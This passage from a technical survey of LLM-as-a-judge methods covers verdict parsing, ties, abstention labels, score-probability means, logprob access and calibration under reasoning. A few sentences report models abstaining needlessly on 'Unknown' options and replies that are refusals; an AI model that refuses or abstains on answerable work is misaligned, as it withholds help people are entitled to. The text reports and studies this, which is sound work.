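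Even with a generous token cap, a judge doesn't always give a usable verdict, and researchers then have to decide how to count the missing one. *PRIMEAPE* treats an unreadable verdict as an error. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, study a metric that accepts a mathematical solution only if a judge approves its reasoning. The judge rules three times, with up to 16,384 tokens each time, and approvals have to outnumber rejections. A judgment that runs out of tokens counts as neither, so if all three run out, the solution fails although the judge never rejected it. To check how much this could matter, Taşaltı and colleagues recount every unfinished judgment as an approval. The resulting change in the metric is an upper limit on the effect, because some of those judgments would have ended in rejection.

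### The first token may not be the verdict

Software can avoid parsing the reply by choosing the option letter with the highest probability as the first token. This works only if the model would have started its reply with its answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested that assumption on six chat models, using survey questions and MMLU. They compared the most probable first-token letter with the option the model chose in its full reply.

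For the smallest model, Llama 2 7B, the letter ranked highest at the first token differed from the answer in the text on up to 66.2% of the survey questions. On MMLU, with a prompt that asked for a single letter, the two still differed 51.4% of the time, and accuracy was 34.9% by the first token and 41.0% by the text. For Mixtral, they differed 9.0% of the time and the accuracies almost matched. Some replies began with a pleasantry such as "Sure" or were refusals, and in those cases the ranking of letters at the first token had little to do with what the model went on to write.

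Adding a dummy question with "Answer: C" to the prompt as a formatting example made things worse. The first-token method then chose C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while the choices in the model's full replies were spread more evenly. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that text answers were also more robust when the researchers altered the questions. The two methods were about equally robust only for one of the models tested, where they already agreed.

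These models are long out of date, and current judges follow a short format much better. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges were tested in five formats with reasoning off and a 16-token limit, and at least 99.8% of each judge's verdicts were readable in every format. The best judges in Laddha and colleagues' study did equally well in ten tokens, though Llama-3.2-1B produced a readable verdict only 94% of the time. That model's accuracy was only 43%, so even readable verdicts may not be sensible.

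### What a small set of options leaves out

Gondara and colleagues were interested in a different loss. They had the judges score 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts, in order to keep the best answer to each prompt as training data. If two answers tie for the top score, the choice between them is random. A judge that can only accept or reject produces a lot of ties:

| Format | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Effective number of levels |
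|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 77–78% | 1.7–2.0 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 60–66% | 3.3–4.2 |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 40–47% | 7.0–9.9 |

The effective number of levels is

*D* = 1 / Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>²

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of answers that receive score *i*. A judge that used ten scores equally often would have a *D* of 10. The 0–100 scale offers 101 scores but behaves like one with seven to ten, since judges strongly prefer multiples of five.

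The extra levels carried some information. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge, the chosen answer was among GPT-4's top-scored answers for 50.5% of prompts with accept or reject, 58.2% with the five-point scale and 60.7% with the 0–100 scale, compared with 35.7% for choosing at random. But when the researchers trained small models on the selected answers, they couldn't detect a difference between the formats. They used only the judge's most likely verdict each time. Weighting the possible verdicts by their probabilities, as G-Eval does, would break most of the ties without any more text.

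Direct comparison can also break ties, because a judge that gives two answers the same score may still be able to tell them apart. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) looked at 3,662 pairs in which one answer was better but GPT-5 had given both the same score out of 100. When GPT-5 was asked which answer was better and allowed to call a tie, it chose a side in 97.9% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

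Sometimes a tie is the right verdict. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the replies of two models. The median tie rate was 11.4% over all well-sampled pairs of models, and 21.1% for pairs where neither model had a clear lead. Dropping the ties made the differences between closely matched models look larger. A judge with no tie option must pick a winner even when two replies are equally good, which is when an irrelevant feature such as their order can most easily decide the verdict.

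Offering a tie doesn't guarantee that the judge will use it. Gondara and colleagues had their judges compare an answer with an exact copy of itself. Two judges called a tie 95.8% and 99.6% of the time. The third, Nemotron-30B, did so only 42.3% of the time and otherwise strongly favoured whichever copy came first. This test is easy to run when setting up a pairwise judge, because the right verdict is known in advance.

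Many researchers create ties another way, by running each comparison in both orders and calling it a tie if the verdicts conflict. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) examined cases where four votes, with varying prompts and orders, split two against two. For a Qwen judge, 905 of 929 such splits came from choosing whichever answer came first. Nearly all of a Gemma judge's splits were also position effects. A tie of this kind shows that the judge is unreliable on the pair, but the two answers could still differ greatly in quality.

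*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) interprets a tie according to how the two answers differ. A tie means that the judge has ignored the citation display if that is the only difference between the answers, but if one answer is moderately better, it means that the judge can no longer tell them apart. A rise in the overall tie rate therefore doesn't show whether the judge has improved or got worse.

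### When judges won't use "conflicting" or "not enough evidence"

A model may choose an "unsure" option too readily. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" to true-or-false questions, and every model tested abstained far more often. When the researchers removed the option, the models correctly answered most of the questions they had abstained on. Guessing alone would get half of them right, so this is weaker evidence of needless caution than it seems. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that models are usually right to abstain when they do, and that more accurate models aren't reliably better at recognising when they should.

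Both studies tested models answering questions. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, June 2026) found the opposite problem in judges. The judges fact-checked claims using four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting and not enough evidence. The test set had 150 claims that annotators had labelled conflicting and 35 that they had labelled as lacking evidence. Each judge received the evidence the annotators had collected, so it couldn't have missed one side because of a poor search.

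One of the claims is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges read both parts and ruled "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

Without the "conflicting" option, the panel took a side on 88.7% of the conflicting claims, even though it could still answer "not enough evidence". With the option, it took a side on 18.7%. Most of these errors therefore came from the missing option, though some remained after Xu added it. In 13 of the 27 remaining errors with complete votes, one judge declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it.

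Xu then tested four newer judges one at a time. The table shows how often each took a side when it shouldn't have:

| Judge | Conflicting claims, detailed prompt | Conflicting claims, neutral prompt | Too little evidence, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 20.0% |

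The detailed prompt lists four situations that call for "conflicting", forbids the judge to turn such a case into "refuted", and gives three worked examples that all end in "conflicting". The neutral prompt only names the four labels and explains each in a clause. Under the neutral prompt, the judges took a side on about six in ten conflicting claims, so adding a label to the list of options is not enough. However, the judges also wrongly called more one-sided claims conflicting under the detailed prompt than under the neutral one.

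The labels are also open to doubt. When two people independently applied the same written rules to 20 of the claims, they agreed on only 10 labels, and there was no claim that both labeled as conflicting. Xu therefore treats the rates as departures from the dataset's labels and doesn't claim that people would confirm them.

Misreading the evidence doesn't seem to be the main cause, at least for two of the judges. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked each judge whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation, and requested a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. Where they had rightly taken a side, they found both for only 7.5% and 11.6% of claims, respectively. The other two judges failed a check on the question itself, so their answers are inconclusive. Even a judge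 that finds a conflict when asked about it may not have considered it while ruling.

Three of the four judges did better when they listed the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of taking a side fell from 29.3% to 18.0%, but it also called more one-sided claims conflicting (20%, up from 9%). GPT-OSS-120B's rate fell from 48.3% to 38.9% without that side effect. The ordinary prompt already asked for one to three sentences of reasoning, so the study didn't measure how often the judges would have taken a side with no reasoning at all.

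Xu also tried to use token probabilities to check whether "conflicting" had been a close second. In the first attempt, the judge had to answer with a single letter. The letter wasn't always the first token, and the next most likely tokens were punctuation marks and fragments of text. The other three verdict letters had log probabilities between −24 and −30, or probabilities of less than one in 26 billion.

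The second attempt went back to the original prompt and located the token where the verdict began, so that the competing tokens were real verdicts. Over 279 replies from GPT-OSS-120B, the chosen verdict never had a probability below 0.99998. In all 57 cases where the judge had wrongly taken a side on a conflicting claim, "conflicting" wasn't among the twenty most likely tokens. The model had already committed to a verdict in its written reasoning before it reached that token. This matches what Yaldiz and colleagues found when they swapped one rationale for another, and it means that the probability of a verdict token after reasoning can't be used to tell how close the decision was.

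## What does the probability of the verdict token still tell us?

The near-certain verdict tokens that Xu and Yaldiz and colleagues measured all came after written reasoning. A judge that gives a score without reasoning first often spreads its probability over several scores, and the spread can separate two answers that would otherwise tie.

Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to *K*. Dividing the probabilities of the tokens for 1 to *K* by their total gives a probability distribution *P*(*k*) over the scores. The mode is the score with the highest probability, and the mean is G-Eval's weighted average, Σ *k* · *P*(*k*).

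Here is an invented example with two answers, A and B, first with a bare score and then with a score that follows a rationale:

| | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, bare | 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 3 | 3.85 |
| B, bare | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 | 3 | 2.85 |
| A, after a rationale | 0 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3 | 3.03 |
| B, after a rationale | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0 | 3 | 3.00 |

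The bare score distributions for A and B both have a mode of 3. The remaining probability is on higher scores for A and mostly on lower scores for B, so A's mean is a full point higher. If we drew one score at random from each distribution, A's would be higher 67% of the time and B's 8% of the time.

In the last two rows, the judge has written a rationale for each answer, and both rationales end by calling the answer adequate. Nearly all the probability is now on 3, and the gap between the means has shrunk from 1 to 0.03, which a small change in the prompt could easily reverse. The judge may have been just as uncertain about each answer before it started writing, but the verdict token no longer reflects that uncertainty. This is plausible because the reasoning swap suggests that the model mostly copies its verdict from the rationale.

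There is a standard argument for preferring the mean, which Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, apply to judges. If *Y* is the score a person would give and *a* is the score we report, then

E[(*Y* − *a*)²] = Var(*Y*) + (mean − *a*)²

so reporting the mean gives the smallest expected squared error. For answer A, the variance is about 0.63. Reporting 3.85 therefore has an expected squared error of 0.63, and reporting 3 has one of 1.35. The mode is the better report only if an exact match is all that counts. But this argument assumes that the judge's probabilities match how people's scores are really distributed, and nothing guarantees that they do.

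### Four judges, with and without reasons

Wang and colleagues, who gave the example of the two short stories, tested the weighted average in March 2025. They used GPT-4o and three much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, to pick the better answer in pairs from RewardBench and MT-Bench. The judge either scored each answer from 1 to 9 in a separate prompt, scored both in one prompt, or named the better one. When a prompt contained both answers, the researchers ran the judge with the answers in each order and averaged the results. They tested each format with and without reasoning before the verdict.

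Counting MT-Bench and each of the four parts of RewardBench separately, there are 4 · 3 · 2 · 5 = 120 comparisons between the mean and the mode. The mean did better in 92 of them, but the comparisons share judges and questions, so they provide less evidence than 120 independent tests would.

Averaging the verdict probabilities can help even when the judge only names a winner. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when B comes first. Its most likely verdicts conflict, so the usual rule is to count a tie. But the average probability for A is 0.65, so A wins, because the verdict for A had a much higher probability (0.9) than the verdict for B (0.6).

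With the mean, prompts without reasoning beat prompts with reasoning in 30 of the 40 scoring cases. For judges that scored each RewardBench answer alone, removing the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 points with the mode. Better scores alone should have produced similar gains with both, so the 5.1-point difference suggests that most of the gain with the mean came from information outside the top score.

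Wang and colleagues explain this by the sharpening effect shown in the invented example. Reasoning collapses the spread of the distribution, so the mean adds little to the mode. They measured the spread for only two of the four judges, so for the other two the explanation rests on the accuracy figures. Sharpening also explains why researchers who saw only the judges' text could miss the effect, since a bare score of 3 looks the same whether the judge gave it a probability of 0.45 or 0.98.

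These results don't show that a bare score beats long reasoning, because the judges in this study wrote ordinary visible rationales and none of them had a thinking mode. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, small Qwen3 judges gained more on RewardBench from thinking than these judges gained by leaving the rationale out. The fairest test would compare the mean of one recent model's bare scores with the same model's verdicts after thinking.

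### Where small judges needed the rationale

When the judge had to name the better answer instead of scoring, the smaller models needed to reason to stay accurate. In the most extreme case, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without reasoning.

Sharpening probably matters less when the judge is choosing between two answers. A nine-point scale can express slight differences, and a rationale can make them harder to see, but a two-way choice has much less detail to lose. Without a rationale, the judge also has to do the whole comparison before the first token of its verdict, which a small model may not manage in one pass.

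But a loss of 42 points suggests a more basic problem than a missed comparison. Prometheus-2 is an evaluation model fine-tuned to write feedback before its verdict. A prompt that forbids the feedback is very different from its training, so its probabilities for the verdict token may mean very little. Reading the distribution more carefully can't help if those probabilities are meaningless.

### Newer judges and finer scales

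Three of Wang and colleagues' judges have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the fourth, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. *JudgeMoE*, from October 2026, partly replicates their work with six judges, including the newer Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-8B. Its prompts tell the judge to return only a score. It compares the judges' scores, on five scales from 1–3 to 1–100, with human ratings of texts including summaries, dialogue, explanations and translations. The mean correlated better with the human ratings than the mode did in most runs where both could be measured. Each scale did best for at least one combination of judge and dataset.

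This supports using the mean rather than the mode on newer models. It doesn't test the finding about reasoning, because none of the prompts asked for any.

The researchers also trained a small model to combine the six judges' outputs, and varied what it could see:

| Information from each judge | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Mode only | 0.263 |
| Mean only | 0.310 |
| Mode and mean | 0.367 |
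| Summaries of the distribution | 0.378 |

The mean was more useful than the mode, but having both was better, so the mean must leave out some information. For example, if one judge puts half its probability on 1 and half on 3, and another puts all of it on 2, both have a mean of 2, even though the first is split between a bad score and a good one and the second puts everything on a middling score. With only two possible verdicts, the mean loses nothing, because a single number describes the whole distribution. The last step in the table, from 0.367 to 0.378, was small enough to be due to chance.

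Using a stronger judge can help more than finding a better way to read a weak judge's verdicts. On four matched tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 alone had an average correlation of 0.571 with human judgments, compared with 0.497 for six small judges combined. When Qwen2.5-7B scored translations on a five-point scale, its scores had a correlation of −0.148 with human judgments, so it had a slight tendency to score worse translations higher.

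*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) used the distribution to reduce contradictions, in which a judge scores one answer higher but prefers the other when it compares them directly. With Llama-3.1-70B as judge, these contradictions fell from 23.32% of pairs to 14.89%. The method asks for a score out of 100, takes the mean of the distribution, and rescales it to five points, so the finer scale may explain part of the drop.

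Part of the fall also comes from the study counting it as a conflict when two answers get the same score but the judge prefers one of them. Mean scores rarely tie exactly, so most of these pairs now have a higher-scoring answer, and even breaking the ties at random would settle about half of them correctly. The better evidence is that accuracy held up or improved.

For direct comparisons, *TrustJudge* adds each outcome's probabilities across both presentation orders, as in the example with 0.9 and 0.4. With this method, the share of verdict sets that no ranking could fit fell from 15.22% to 4.40%. Most of the original violations involved ties, such as calling A equal to B and B equal to C but preferring A to C. A method that produces fewer ties will therefore produce fewer violations, whether or not it breaks the ties correctly.

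### Yes-or-no verdicts

A verifier that answers "yes" or "no" also gives more than one bit of information. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) defines its score as

*p*(yes) = *q*(yes) / (*q*(yes) + *q*(no))

where *q* adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express a verdict. The adding up matters because "Yes", "yes" and "YES" can be separate tokens. If they have probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and "No" has 0.40, then "No" is the single likeliest token, but the score for "yes" is 0.50 / 0.90, or about 0.56.

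A user can use this score to rank solutions from most to least likely to be correct, or choose a cut-off other than one half, whereas the verdict alone only sorts them into two groups.

Researchers have found the same problem with reasoning in search engines. A reranker sorts search results, often by labelling each passage "true" or "false" for relevance and ranking by the probability of "true". *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025) compares a reranker that reasons first with one trained to give only the label. Once the reasoning reranker had concluded that a passage was relevant, it almost always gave "true" a very high probability, so its scores barely separated very relevant passages from partly relevant ones. The researchers suggest that the label-only model had learned to express partial relevance through its probabilities, although nobody had trained it on degrees of relevance.

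*Beyond Polarization* (2026) reviews later work on reranking, which also found that reasoning pushed scores to the extremes and damaged calibration. The models in that work are trained rerankers rather than general judges, so differences in training could contribute. But the sharpening account predicts this result, and in reranking only the order of the scores matters.

### Which models still show their probabilities?

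Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the whole distribution. Users of closed models depend on what the developer's interface returns, and Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that it has tended to return less:

| Model | Release | Token probabilities | Most alternatives shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | yes | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | no | – |
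| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | yes | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no | – |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | no | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | depends on settings | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | no | – |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | depends on settings | 5 |
| All Claude models | – | no | – |

Five alternatives can't cover a nine-point scale, and some of the five may be spaces or different spellings of the same score. The resulting error in the mean is small if the missing probability is small. If the visible scores hold 97%, for example, the missing 3% can shift the mean by at most 0.03 · 8 = 0.24 points. That wouldn't change the order of the bare scores in the invented example, but it could change the order of scores that are closer together.

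Whether GPT-5.2 returns token probabilities seems to depend on whether reasoning is on. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (logprobs are the logarithms of the token probabilities). Another user, in a thread about *GPT-5.1/5.2*, did get probabilities with reasoning effort set to "none", but got an empty list when asking for the output in a fixed JSON format, a common way to make a verdict easy to extract. These are users' reports about particular versions, and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since. If the restriction still holds, nobody outside OpenAI can get a score based on token probabilities from GPT-6.2 Astra, because users can't switch its reasoning off.

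Even when token probabilities are available, they may not be the best signal on recent models. Hsiao compared G-Eval and verbalised confidence against expert ratings of summaries, using four GPT models that return probabilities. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, agreement with the experts rose steadily for verbalised confidence but went up and down for G-Eval. On the two GPT-5 models, verbalised confidence also held up better on qualities that experts disagreed about.

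The two methods differ in more than how they read confidence, though. G-Eval asked for a rating, while Hsiao's full method warned the judge against overconfidence and had it argue both sides before ruling. A simpler version of Hsiao's method, without the warning or the arguments, also improved across the generations, so those additions can't explain the whole trend. Another weakness is that robustness is measured as the slope of the judge's agreement with experts against the experts' agreement with each other, so a judge that did equally badly on every quality would have a perfect slope of zero.

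### Sampling when the probabilities are hidden

Without token probabilities, a user can run the judge several times and average the scores. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares ways of combining five sampled scores on BIGGEN-Bench, a benchmark with human ratings. For every judge, with or without reasoning, the average correlated better with the human ratings than the median, the majority score or a single most likely score did. When GPT-4o had scoring criteria and a reference answer, it agreed with people about equally well whether or not it reasoned first.

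Five samples are enough for large differences but not for small ones. For the bare scores of A and B in the invented example, the standard error of the difference between two five-sample averages is

√((0.63 + 0.53) / 5) ≈ 0.48

so a true gap of one point will nearly always show up with A ahead. If the gap were 0.1 and the spreads stayed the same, it would take more than 400 samples of each answer to make the gap twice its standard error. Reading the probabilities gives the mean exactly, from a single pass.

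Sampling a reasoned verdict several times is useful even when the probabilities are visible, because the judge's uncertainty appears only across runs. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) found that thinking judges are still noisy when they compare two answers only once. Its method has the judge reason and rate many times, then fits a model to all the votes, including ties. A majority vote would treat a 5–4 split and a 9–0 split as the same verdict. Preserving that difference requires generating nine full reasoning traces, whereas a bare verdict with visible probabilities needs one token.

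## Does reasoning make a model's confidence more accurate?

A judge's probabilities can rank answers well even if they are all too high. But someone who accepts every verdict above 90% and sends the rest to a person needs about nine in ten of the accepted verdicts to be right. The usual measure of this is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right:

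ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (*n*<sub>m</sub> / *n*) · |acc<sub>m</sub> − conf<sub>m</sub>|

Here *n* is the number of verdicts, *n*<sub>m</sub> the number in bin *m*, and acc<sub>m</sub> and conf<sub>m</sub> the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. In this invented example, a judge gives 100 bare verdicts and then rules on the same cases after reasoning:

| | Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Difference |
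|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 0 |
| Bare | 80% | 50 | 38 (76%) | 0.04 |
| Reasoned | 98% | 100 | 80 (80%) | 0.18 |

The bare verdicts have an ECE of 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 0.04 = 0.02, compared with 0.18 for the reasoned ones. Reasoning raised accuracy from 68% to 80%, but average confidence from 70% to 98%. A model can therefore become more accurate but worse calibrated, because its confidence can grow faster than its accuracy.

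A judge with a low ECE can still report confidence that doesn't help find its errors. For instance, a judge that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% for every verdict has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the earlier example, AUROC falls from 0.59 to 0.5. The Brier score, or average squared error, improves slightly, from 0.212 to 0.192, because it also depends on accuracy, so whether reasoning improved that judge's confidence depends on the measure.

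Most of the studies below measure a model's confidence in its own answers, not a judge's confidence in its verdict on another model's answer. Evidence from judges is scarcer and comes at the end of the section.

### Token probabilities get worse

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models the questions in MMLU, the exam-style benchmark. Each model answered once with only a letter and once after step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers took the probability of the chosen letter as its confidence. Accuracy rose with reasoning, but ECE got worse for five of the seven models. These are the results for five of the seven, first on all questions and then only on questions where the model chose the same letter both times:

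| Model | All, direct | All, reasoned | Same answer, direct | Same answer, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The last two columns are the best evidence because the answers, and therefore accuracy, are the same in both, so any change in ECE must come from the model's confidence. ECE rose for all seven models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still did better overall, so for them the benefit on questions where reasoning changed the answer must have outweighed the extra overconfidence.

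Confidence also rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. We would expect this if the answer token mostly repeats the conclusion of the preceding text, as the reasoning swap suggested. The probability may still carry some information. In one example that Fu and colleagues picked out, a model assigned a probability of 94% to a wrong option after coherent but mistaken reasoning, whereas correct reasoning led to probabilities above 99%.

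### Stated confidence often gets better

Verbalised confidence gives nearly the opposite result. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions, two factual and four built from harder multiple-choice exams. In 33 of the 36 settings, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration.

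The researchers told each model to solve the question step by step, then reason about how sure it was, then pick one of ten levels of confidence, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). Some reasoning models rarely reasoned about how sure they were, so the researchers inserted a sentence to start that step. The counterparts got the same instructions, so they wrote out reasoning too. The 33 wins are therefore evidence that long, exploratory reasoning beats ordinary step-by-step reasoning. They don't show that any reasoning beats none.

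Better accuracy doesn't fully explain the reasoning models' better calibration. On TriviaQA, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.129 for its non-reasoning counterpart, though their accuracy was almost the same (72.7% and 71.8%). The counterpart put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence levels. On NonambigQA, the other factual set, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its counterpart (57.0% against 64.0%) but better calibrated (ECE of 0.209 against 0.246).

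The count of 33 may be unreliable because the published results for two different models, QwQ and Qwen3-32B with thinking on, are identical to three decimals on every measure. One set is probably a copying error, in which case the 36 settings cover only five reasoning models. The duplication also casts doubt on what should be the study's cleanest comparison, Qwen3 with thinking on and off, where the reported ECE on TriviaQA is 0.063 with thinking on and 0.207 with it off.

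Yoon and colleagues then cut off each trace after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its tokens, and had the model give an answer and a confidence level at each point. The reasoning models' confidence generally became steadily more accurate as they had more of the trace. The other models' confidence did not, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best with no reasoning.

To find out which parts of the trace mattered, the researchers had GPT-4.1 remove hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", or remove every alternative and change of direction so that only the support for the final answer remained. They also tried dropping the model's reasoning about its own confidence. The model then stated its answer and confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA for the Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs:

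| Trace | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| No reasoning about confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| No hedging phrases | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives left accuracy intact but made ECE almost four times as large, slightly higher than with no trace. This isn't very surprising, since the model then saw only one side of the case. A judge's short rationale is often one-sided too, so if the result carries over to judges, asking for a brief justification may do little to make their stated confidence more accurate.

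Without hedging phrases, the model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%. Answers at 95% were mostly right and those at 65% were mostly wrong, so confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better and AUROC improved. Expected calibration error (ECE) got worse because 65% was far too high for answers that were mostly wrong.

Models without special training in reasoning can also benefit. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 when its prompt included three examples of exploratory reasoning. But adding "Wait" to the end of the reasoning models' traces to make them continue didn't reliably improve calibration, so length alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit.

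### Does a larger thinking budget cause overconfidence?

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. The model read 300 statements from reports by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, and had to say whether experts had "low", "medium", "high" or "very high" confidence in each. In a second test, it had to say how strong the World Health Organization's cancer agency considered the evidence that various substances and exposures cause cancer.

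On the climate statements, accuracy was 41.7% without thinking. It peaked at 45.0% with a thinking budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum budget. The early gain was only ten statements, which could easily be chance, but the drop from the peak was 28 statements. On the cancer classifications, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as thinking was turned on, and was 62.2% at the maximum budget.

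To measure overconfidence, Lacombe and colleagues converted the four climate labels into scores from 0 to 3 and compared the model's average with the experts'. Overconfidence rose from 6% to 21.3% as the budget increased from 0 to 384 tokens. On the cancer classifications, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens.

This task is close to judging, because the model assesses someone else's statement and picks from a fixed set of labels. But the "confidence" it assesses is the experts' confidence in the statement. The model didn't report how confident it was in its own labels, so the study can't provide an ECE. A model could overrate the evidence and still report low confidence in its ratings. An average can also look perfect when every label is wrong, if the errors cancel out.

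Searching the web raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the climate statements to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that the model lacked evidence, not reasoning. That is plausible, but the search may instead have found the answers, because the IPCC reports are public and print the experts' confidence in brackets after each statement.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, attribute such overconfidence to rationalisation. As a model writes reasons for an answer it already favours, its confidence grows while its chance of being right stays the same. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions, asking for a direct answer, two or three sentences of reasoning, structured steps, or an exhaustive solution with checks. The last column below is the sum of accuracy and overconfidence:

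| Reasoning | Accuracy | Reported ECE | Overconfidence, in points | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 0.044 | 49.3 | 95.4% |
| Light | 73.2% | 0.104 | 24.9 | 98.1% |
| Medium | 65.3% | 0.050 | 33.6 | 98.9% |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 0.015 | 24.5 | 98.4% |

By the reported ECE, calibration was worst with light reasoning and best with heavy reasoning. But these ECE figures can't be right if they describe the same responses as the overconfidence figures. The differences within bins can't add up to less than the overall difference, so

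ECE ≥ |average confidence − accuracy|

With no reasoning, ECE would have to be at least 0.493, not 0.044. If the overconfidence figures are the correct ones, they suggest that reasoning made the model's confidence more accurate. The model was about 95% to 99% confident in every condition, and it was most overconfident without reasoning because it got the most questions wrong then.

Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge other limits. Only 42% of the responses were usable. The unusable ones may include responses that hedged instead of giving a number, and excluding those would make the rest look more confident. Each level of reasoning had only about 40 to 50 usable responses. They tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, only without reasoning. The study is very weak evidence that reasoning makes confidence drift.

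### Two different questions

Asking for confidence before reasoning and asking afterwards are different questions, as Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, point out. Beforehand, a model can only estimate whether it is likely to solve the problem. Afterwards, it can estimate whether this particular answer is right:

before: *P*(correct | question)

after: *P*(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

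A model's confidence before reasoning and its confidence after answering can differ even when both are well calibrated. Suppose a model solves a problem in 24 of 32 attempts. The ideal confidence before each attempt is 75%. Afterwards, it is 100% for the 24 correct answers and 0% for the other eight. The CALIBER training method uses these targets. The model states a confidence, reasons, answers, and then states a second confidence. Training rewards the first for matching the share of correct answers over 32 attempts, and the second for matching whether that particular answer was correct.

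In one of the examples, one person has flu, 196 people have been infected after two rounds, and the model must work out how many people each person infects per round. The model's confidence was 80% before it started. It set up the wrong equation, got about 13.5 where the answer had to be a whole number, and guessed 14. It then lowered its confidence to 30%. Only the attempt could have revealed that something was wrong. The correct answer is 13. Each round multiplies the total by 14 (14 · 14 = 196), so each infected person infects 13 others.

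The averages show the same effect. Before reasoning, the 30-billion-parameter version's confidence on mathematics averaged 93.6% for problems it later got right and 91.2% for those it got wrong. After reasoning, the averages were 86.8% and 64.6%. A comparison method that asked for confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023, almost the same as CALIBER's 0.022, but its AUROC was 0.508, compared with CALIBER's 0.797. It gave nearly the same number every time, and that number was close to its overall accuracy.

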